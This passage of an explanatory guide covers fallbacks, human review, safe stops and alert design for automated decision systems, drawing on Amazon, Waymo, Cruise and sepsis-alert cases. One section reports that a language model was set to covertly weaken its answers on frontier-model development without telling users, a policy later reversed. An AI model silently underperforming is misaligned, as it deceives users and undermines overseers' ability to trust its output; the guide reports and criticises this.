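
d ≤ v²/(2a) + v × t = 4 + 2 = 6 metres.

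If the monitor waited until the truck was 5 metres from an obstacle before switching, the truck could hit it even if the simple controller worked perfectly. Switching at 20 metres would be safe, but the truck would hardly move in a busy warehouse. The proof also depends on the distance sensor working correctly. When both controllers and the monitor read the same sensor, one fault in it disables all three.

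The insurer can copy this design wherever it can measure what it wants to limit. Suppose automatic payments must never exceed $5 million a day, and no single payment can exceed $500,000. A monitor that stops automatic payments once the day's total passes $4.5 million enforces the limit, whatever the model recommends. The insurer can't limit wrongful refusals this way, because counting them would require knowing which claims are valid.

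### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Gabrielson reports that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks for critical failures. His first example is a program that runs out of memory on one machine. A programmer could add a second way of allocating memory, perhaps on a slower disk, for when the first fails. To test it properly, the programmer would have to make a machine run short of memory at exactly the right moment. The slower method might compete with other programs for the disk and make things worse. Years could pass before the code ran on a customer's machine, and by then the programmer would have forgotten how it worked.

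The same difficulties grow when many machines depend on each other. Gabrielson illustrates this with an outage of Amazon's retail website in about 2001:

1. Amazon added a feature that showed up-to-date shipping speeds for every product. Some pages listed 25 products or more.
2. The speeds were in a supply chain database, which couldn't keep up with the website's queries. Engineers added a cache, a store of recent answers, as a separate process on each web server.
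3. They also wrote a fallback. If the cache failed, the web server would query the database directly. This worked for months.
4. The caches then all failed at around the same time, and every web server turned to the database.
5. The database locked up. Web server processes waited for its answers and could do nothing else, so the whole website went down.
6. Amazon's fulfilment centres, where staff pack and send orders, needed the same database. They stopped worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

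Without the fallback, customers would have seen product pages with no shipping speeds. Simulating the failure of one cache wouldn't have exposed the danger, because the database could handle the queries from one server. The engineers had built the cache because they knew the database couldn't handle the queries from all the servers, so the fallback relied on capacity the database didn't have.

Engineers now call an overload that sustains itself a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Users and programs that get no answer retry, and these extra requests can keep the database overloaded even after the cache is working again.

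Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted over three days. In more than 55% of cases, operators recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by rejecting requests. Repairing a server may therefore not be enough to end an outage at the insurer, which may also have to stop accepting new claims for a while.

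The study supports Gabrielson's warning about load, but most of its evidence concerns retries, which he prefers to fallbacks. He recognises that retries can also add load. Amazon tracks its overall retry rates and alerts engineers when retries become frequent. It also uses proactive retries, where software always sends the extra requests, so a failure adds no load. His broader claim that fallbacks usually make outages worse is based on Amazon's experience and this one detailed case.

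### Alternatives, and when a fallback is still needed

Gabrielson would rather spend the effort on making the main route more reliable. He also recommends sending data in advance to the places that need it, as Amazon does with the temporary credentials that programs on its rented servers use to prove their identity. The credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short outage in the delivery system affects nobody.

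Another option is to return an error and let the calling program handle it. The insurer's web form could save the claim and show the policyholder a message to expect a decision by the evening. For most claims this is better than an immediate decision by a crude rule, and it adds no load to the failing system.

If an organisation does need a second mechanism, Gabrielson wants it to run all the time. For each request, the software could get an answer from both mechanisms and pick one at random, so that engineers would soon notice if either stopped working. He counts this as failover because both answers are equally valid.

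A decision system can follow this advice only in part, because a fixed rule usually makes worse decisions than the model. Suppose the rule gets 3% of claims wrong and the model gets 0.8% wrong. Letting the rule decide 1,000 claims a day would cause 22 extra mistakes a day, at a cost of $11,000. The insurer could instead run the rule on every claim and record its answers, but act on only 100 of them a day. That would cost about $1,100 a day and still test the whole process, including the letter and the payment.

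Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. When an airport's display boards fail, staff write flight information on whiteboards. These are hard to read and contain mistakes, but passengers still have to find their gates. A fallback is worth having when waiting would do harm and every copy of the main system could fail together, as copies of a model can when they share a fault from training. The fallback should need less from shared databases and servers than the system it replaces. Amazon's direct queries did not meet this requirement.

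### Weaker models as a safety measure

Developers of language models also use fallbacks when nothing has broken. They send some requests to a weaker model because the stronger one might be dangerously good at the task.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. They flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests, and the user received a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. It had set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also flagged harmless requests.

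OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that newer ones have since replaced. Automated monitors looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a weaker model. Security professionals could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

Anthropic's fallbacks now form a chain. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests to the current Fable models go to Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes further switches from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and from either of them to Opus 4.8. Requests that try to extract a model's private reasoning get no fallback. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads,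 so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

Gabrielson's complaint that fallbacks rarely run doesn't apply here, because people use Opus 4.8 directly and the switch happens every day. But some of his other concerns remain. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the fallback can't run if Opus is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit. The request then comes back as a refusal. Developers also have to configure the fallback on every call through the API, the interface that programs use to reach the model. They can easily forget to do this for a retry button or a secondary agent that builds its own requests.

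### How often requests fall back, and what happens to scores

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. The rate was 2% on GDPval-AA, its test of office work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported a rate of about 35% on *Agents' Last Exam*, a test built from long professional tasks.

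These rates describe different mixes of work, so none of them is the rate a particular customer should expect. A biology laboratory could see nearly every request fall back, while an accounting firm might see very few. The rates also use different units. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens (the pieces of text that models process) for Fable 5.1. The 8% figure was a share of tasks, so the lower number doesn't show that the fallback rate had halved.

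A tester can count the weaker model's answers as part of the product, or count every flagged request as a failure. Vals AI, another testing company, published scores calculated both ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 supplied the right answer to about 38% of all questions in the test.

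*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall pass rate of 22.0% for Fable 5, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. According to The Batch's article, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder, so the gap of about five points isn't a clean measure of how much the fallback lowered performance. If 35% of tasks had fallen back, the combined rate would be about 21% rather than the reported 22.0%, so the published figures probably count slightly different sets of runs.

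Changing a product's classifiers can also change its score, even if the product keeps its name. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch and later restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, about ten points lower than in June. Scores on tasks that involved finding faults from a running system's records fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores on tasks that involved connecting software fell by only two points, and those on a separate test of professional office work hardly changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. The drop was concentrated in debugging, which fits that explanation, although Mercor doesn't give the share of tasks that fell back.

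Both ways of scoring are valid. A customer choosing a product needs the score with fallback, measured on tasks like the customer's own. A researcher estimating what the strongest model can do needs results from that model alone, but the tasks that were not sent to the fallback are not a random sample.

### The restriction that users could not see

Anthropic originally gave Fable 5 one restriction that worked differently. It detected requests about building the most advanced language models and made the model's answers less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the launch version of the model's 319-page system card, its published safety documentation. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

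AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic said the restriction avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, which already banned using Claude to build competing models.

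Anthropic reversed the decision the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said an invisible one can be narrower, which had allowed a quick launch with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The June 11 entry in the revision list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the new version as "a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model".

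The original reasoning has some merit, since each notice helps people who are trying to get around a classifier, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. But because the restriction was hidden, a researcher who received a weakened answer by mistake had no reason to report it, so Anthropic lost one way to check its claim about false positives. Even at 0.03% of traffic, anyone working on language models had to wonder whether a poor suggestion was an ordinary mistake or had been deliberately weakened.

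A company can tell users about a fallback without publishing the details of what triggers it. Anthropic's apps now show a notice and label each answer with the model that produced it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

### Recording which system answered

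An on-screen notice that the system has switched models doesn't help an analyst who studies thousands of answers later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced it.

Once a conversation has fallen back, later API requests may go directly to the weaker model. Bricken and colleagues warn that these later answers carry no fallback marker, because no switch occurs while they are produced. A program that counts markers will therefore undercount fallbacks, and one that records the requested model instead of the model that answered will miss them all. The usage record is the reliable source, since it lists each model that handled the request.

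For every claim, the insurer's log should record the route the claim was meant to take, the system that actually decided it, that system's version and the trigger for any switch. Suppose the model gets 0.8% of its decisions wrong, and a server fault sends a tenth of one day's claims to a fixed rule with a 5% error rate. The combined error rate for that day rises to about 1.2%. If the log records every decision under the model's name, the model's error rate appears to have risen by half, and the insurer may spend weeks retraining it instead of fixing the server.

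## Falling back to a person or a safe stop

If the insurer has no automated substitute it trusts with a claim, it can send the claim to a person, or stop and leave the claim undecided for now. The person may fail to resolve the case, and a stopped system can still do harm, although engineers often assume otherwise. Both problems have occurred with robotaxis in San Francisco, involving one company's cars in 2023 and another's in 2025.

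### What a reviewer needs

Under the cost rule, the burst-pipe claim goes to a reviewer. To notice the extra zero, she needs the plumber's invoice as well as the model's score, and enough time to read both. She also needs the authority to pay the claim without asking the team that runs the model. The insurer needs enough reviewers that one can get to the claim before the delay itself causes harm.

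In Britain, the law treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, explains what counts as meaningful in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). According to the ICO, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the result, and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. This review has to happen for every person, before the decision takes effect, so that it can still affect the outcome. Spot checks aren't enough because they leave some people's decisions unreviewed.

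The guidance is a draft from March 2026. The previous version remains available until the final one is ready, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In a 13 November report on online advertising, the ICO (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The draft lists denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant. If the insurer operated in Britain, its automatic refusals would probably count as solely automated, even if reviewers checked a sample of 200 claims a day. The law generally allows such decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. But the insurer would have to tell people about the decisions, hear their objections and provide a person who can step in.

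A referred claim can also become a solely automated decision if the reviewer only clicks "confirm". The ICO found this among employers who use software to score job applicants. Most of these employers believed the software only supported their hiring managers. But in *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports frequent evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the low-scoring ones. In its case study, a manager is trained to review everyone, but he reads the "green" applications and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them.

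The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million because its software automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and because Uber told drivers too little about this. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, the violations have stopped and Uber has appealed.

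### Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

Even a reviewer with time and authority may accept the machine's output too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion beside each one. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

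*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found much less harm in a trial where each pathologist worked both with and without AI help. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120 the pathologist adopted the wrong answer and did worse as a result. The paper reports this as 0.2% of all readings. It is also 10% of the readings where the model was wrong, which is the more useful figure for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch errors.

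Even so, 10% is far from the radiologists' result. Part of the difference may come from the errors, since the radiologists faced planted ones in 30% of cases and the pathologists faced the model's own in about 2%. Participants' motives also seem to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find bias with experts on such tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

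Effort also affects whether people correct a model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many claims systems add this extra work by letting reviewers agree with the model in one click but making them fill in a form to explain why they overruled it.

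Scepticism alone is a poor safeguard, because a sceptical reviewer can also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets, but the cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting good advice.

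One remedy with some evidence behind it is to withhold the model's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) compared showing clinicians every prediction with withholding some. The clinicians judged three patient cases alone and then six with AI input. Withholding some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, perhaps because some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A reviewer who receives a claim without a score needs to know why the score is missing.

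Another remedy is to tell reviewers the true error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, so the result may not carry over to people. The reviewer checked draft briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up every time and no wrong figure reached the client. When the prompt gave 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. Across the whole experiment, the reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, and all 16 misses came from reviews in which it never looked at such a line.

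The insurer's model gets 1.5% of all claims wrong, but of the 4,000 claims it refers to reviewers each day, it would have got about 720 wrong, or 18%. The insurer could easily mislead reviewers by telling them only that the model is 98.5% accurate, which would give them good reason to skim the referred claims.

If reviewers skim, some referrals cost more than they save. When the model has an 11% chance of error on a claim, letting the system decide costs $55 on average. A reviewer who misses four in five of the model's errors, as the inexperienced radiologists did, leaves an expected loss of $44 and adds $20 in staff time, so the referral costs $64. The insurer would do better to have the reviewer read the invoice and record a decision before seeing the model's, and to make overruling the model as quick as agreeing with it. It could then add claims with known errors to the queue and count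 how many the reviewers catch, though *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

### When referrals outrun the reviewers

The insurer has 40 reviewers who each handle 15 claims an hour, so together they can decide 600 an hour. They normally receive 400. Then the web form breaks as it did in the burst-pipe example, but for everyone, and referrals jump to 2,000 an hour.

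The backlog grows by 1,400 claims an hour and reaches 4,200 after three hours, when an engineer repairs the form. Referrals drop back to 400, but the reviewers can clear the backlog only with their spare capacity of 200 claims an hour:

hours to clear = (surge − capacity) × length of surge / (capacity − normal referrals)

= (2,000 − 600) × 3 / (600 − 400) = 21 hours.

With a ten-hour working day, a three-hour fault leaves the insurer with a backlog for two more days. If reviewers take claims in order, a claim that arrives at the end of the surge waits seven working hours before anyone opens it. To keep up with the surge, each reviewer would have to decide 50 claims an hour, or one every 72 seconds, and few would open an invoice at that speed.

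Ten more reviewers would nearly double the spare capacity and cut the recovery to about 11 hours, but on a normal day the larger team would be idle almost half the time. Catching the fault sooner would cost less than adding reviewers. If an alert led someone to repair the form after 30 minutes, the backlog would stop growing at 700 and clear in three and a half hours.

Because the 4,200 claims share the same fault, an engineer could also correct the damaged field and run them through the model again, which would clear most of them from the queue. For the rest, reviewers could start with the people who suffer most from waiting, such as those without heating, and leave the lost suitcases until later.

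Automated fallbacks can cause the same overload. The insurer's small backup model refers 1,200 claims an hour to reviewers, twice as many as they can handle. The queue grows by 600 claims an hour, so the insurer can use the model only until the backlog becomes too large.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In unclear cases, a car can send a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", the answers slowed, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

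According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help for two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority,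 both reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

The correct number was still enough to obstruct ambulances, fire engines and buses. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, counted 42 separate reports about driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire. One bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes its count is too low because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

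Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars that were already stuck.

The blackout also overloaded the people who were supposed to help when a remote worker couldn't. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for police, fire and ambulance services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Dispatchers had little time to spare because the city received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The SFMTA describes an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the same line five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

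KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. Such a ratio can work when cars need help one at a time and for unrelated reasons, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same hour. Waymo acknowledged introducing the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and said it was now adjusting them to its current scale. Remote workers could easily handle the rate of requests when the fleet was small, but it became too much for them as the fleet grew.

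### What Waymo changed and what its critics wanted

Waymo told the commission that it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as being in a blackout, which tells the cars why the lights are out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents and had a system for deciding which problems to handle first, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

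Marking the region is probably the best of these changes, because one decision replaces hundreds of identical requests. But it works only for causes that somebody has anticipated. The cars also lose a second opinion at junctions where they might need one. Marking the region also doesn't help when an earthquake blocks streets but leaves the traffic lights working.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow well beyond what the shortage of workers alone would cause. Some photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Responding to a car at the back of such a jam achieves nothing until somebody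 frees the one in front, so a queue that treats every car as a separate case will waste much of the workers' effort. Smith also asked what would happen if a blackout took down the mobile network, since the cars would then have no remote help.

The city wants the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of a company's fleet, joint exercises with local agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop. Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. A 2024 state law already requires that, from July 2026, emergency services be able to reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

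Waymo cars were part of another large traffic jam on the Fourth of July, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews. State regulators still gave Waymo final approval in August to expand across the Bay Area and Southern California (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). In November the state banned the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) attributes the ban to recent incidents, not to the blackout.

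### The minimal risk condition

Few people would say that a Waymo car waiting at a dark junction has made a safe stop. The industry's term for a safe stop is "minimal risk condition", which comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE defines levels of driving automation.

Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard defines a "minimal risk condition" only as a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest available, or even low. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum requirement that a stop has to meet to count.

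Smith's proposal would affect how regulators and the public classify these cars. A level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, until a remote worker answers.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

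Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars set off from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She got past the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman reconstructed the next few seconds from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

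| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
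| Within 5 | Remote workers connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | A wheel-slip fault makes the car begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in the road risks another collision. The pullover worked roughly as its designers had intended, but the system had misidentified what had just happened.

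Several things contributed to the false account. The car had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, and she was then so close that its body hid much of her from its laser sensors. A mapping error also helped start the movement. The left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The technical investigators found no broken hardware or software, but acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking.

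The fallback therefore depended on the same perception that had just failed. The warehouse truck has the same weakness, because its two controllers and monitor share one sensor. The car finally stopped because of a separate signal, the spinning of its left front wheel. The wheel spun because her body resisted the car's motion, and the software treated the spin as a fault without knowing its cause. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

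Koopman argues that after a collision, a car shouldn't move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. He would accept a short wait for remote help, even if the car blocks the road. He also argues that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. He is probably right about this case, but a safety driver was at the wheel of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

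The people supporting the car did not make up for its mistake. The remote workers, contractors in Arizona, saw the collision on video and heard the bumps, but 20 minutes later Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor based on their description. Nobody at Cruise seems to have called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Cruise had a written plan for such events, but staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". The crisis team did not clearly establish that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

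Cruise then failed to volunteer information about the dragging in several dealings with regulators and the press. California suspended its permits on 24 October. On 2 November Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind instead of pulling over. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its staff. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, arguably forced Cruise to shut down its service.

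### Choosing where and how to stop

Waymo's cars stayed still when they should have cleared the road. Cruise's car made the opposite mistake, moving off after a crash. Before the crash, Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that got stranded and blocked traffic. Koopman has no direct evidence that this pressure led to a design that moved off almost immediately after an impact, but he can imagine that it did, and it would be an understandable mistake.

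A single default can't be right for both cases, so the choice has to depend on the information the system has. If a car has hit something and its sensors can't locate a person who was nearby, it should stay put and call for help, because blocking a lane does far less harm than dragging someone. If nothing has touched the car and it only has low confidence about how to treat a dark traffic signal, it should get out of the junction, especially if an ambulance is behind it. Designers also have to decide how long the car may wait for a remote answer before it tries something else. In the blackout, this time limit would have mattered more than the wording of the question.

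For the insurer, a safe stop means holding every decision while still accepting new claims. A large suspicious payment can usually wait a day, but a family whose home has flooded needs a hotel tonight. The insurer could stop refusals and large payments but still advance $500 on held claims for urgent repairs or accommodation, and deduct it from the final settlement. If 5% of the 4,200 claims in the backlog were invalid and every claimant received an advance, the insurer would lose up to $105,000 on the invalid claims.

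Every hold should also have a time limit and a planned outcome for when the limit runs out. A claim that no reviewer has opened after two days could go to a manager, or the insurer could pay it automatically if it is small. The claim should not be refused by default, since the policyholder would then lose it only because the queue was long.

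## Choosing what sets off an alert

An early alert about the broken web form would have spared the insurer's reviewers most of their backlog. To send one, the software needs something to measure, a threshold, and a period over which to measure it.

Some alerts concern a single case, such as a refusal that looks wrong. Others concern the whole system and fire when a rate or a total leaves its normal range. The insurer might use these five:

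| Subject | Measure | Threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claim | Score for how likely the decision is to be seriously wrong | Any score above a cut-off | Before the letter goes out |
| Error rate | Mistakes that reviewers find in 200 randomly chosen decisions | 6 or more | One day |
| Drift | Difference between current claims and past claims | Population stability index above 0.2 | One week |
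| Fallback rate | Share of claims that the backup model decides | Above 1% | Ten minutes |
| Missing data | Share of form fields that reach the model empty | Above 5%, when 2% is normal | One hour |

### Rare mistakes and false alarms

Suppose the single-claim alert has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it fires on 90% of the seriously wrong decisions. Its specificity is 99%, meaning that it stays silent on 99% of the others. The system makes 100,000 decisions a day and 100 of them are seriously wrong, so

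true alerts = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alerts = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

precision = 90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%.

About eleven in twelve alerts would be false, even though the alert gives the right signal on 99% of all decisions. This is because the base rate, the share of decisions that are seriously wrong, is only 0.1%, so there are 999 other decisions for every seriously wrong one.

| Version of the alert | True alerts | False alerts | Serious mistakes missed | Precision |
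|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 999 | 10 | 8% |
| Sensitivity of 99% | 99 | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 10 | 47% |
| Only claims above $10,000 | 54 | 49 | 46 | 52% |

Higher sensitivity barely changes precision, because the false alerts remain. Higher specificity raises it much more, but usually has a drawback. If the insurer raises the cut-off to achieve this, sensitivity falls. With a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 60%, precision would be 38%, and the alert would miss 40 serious mistakes a day instead of 10.

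The last row assumes that 5,000 claims a day exceed $10,000 and that 60 of the serious mistakes are among them. Watching only these claims raises the base rate to 1.2%, but the other 40 serious mistakes can no longer trigger an alert.

An alert with low precision can still be worth having. At $20 each, checking 1,089 alerts a day costs $21,780, or $242 for each serious mistake found, which is cheap if such a mistake costs thousands. But the checks would use more than half of the reviewers' spare capacity of 200 claims an hour, and people tend to stop reading alerts that are nearly always false.

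### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health records software, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. An alert fires when the score passes a threshold.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Its precision was 12%, meaning that 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, compared with about 7% of all stays. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction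 tool less accurate than claimed*.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, against 0.63 in the Michigan test. AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict cases that clinicians had already recognised. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65.

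A correct alert can also come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments in Houston.

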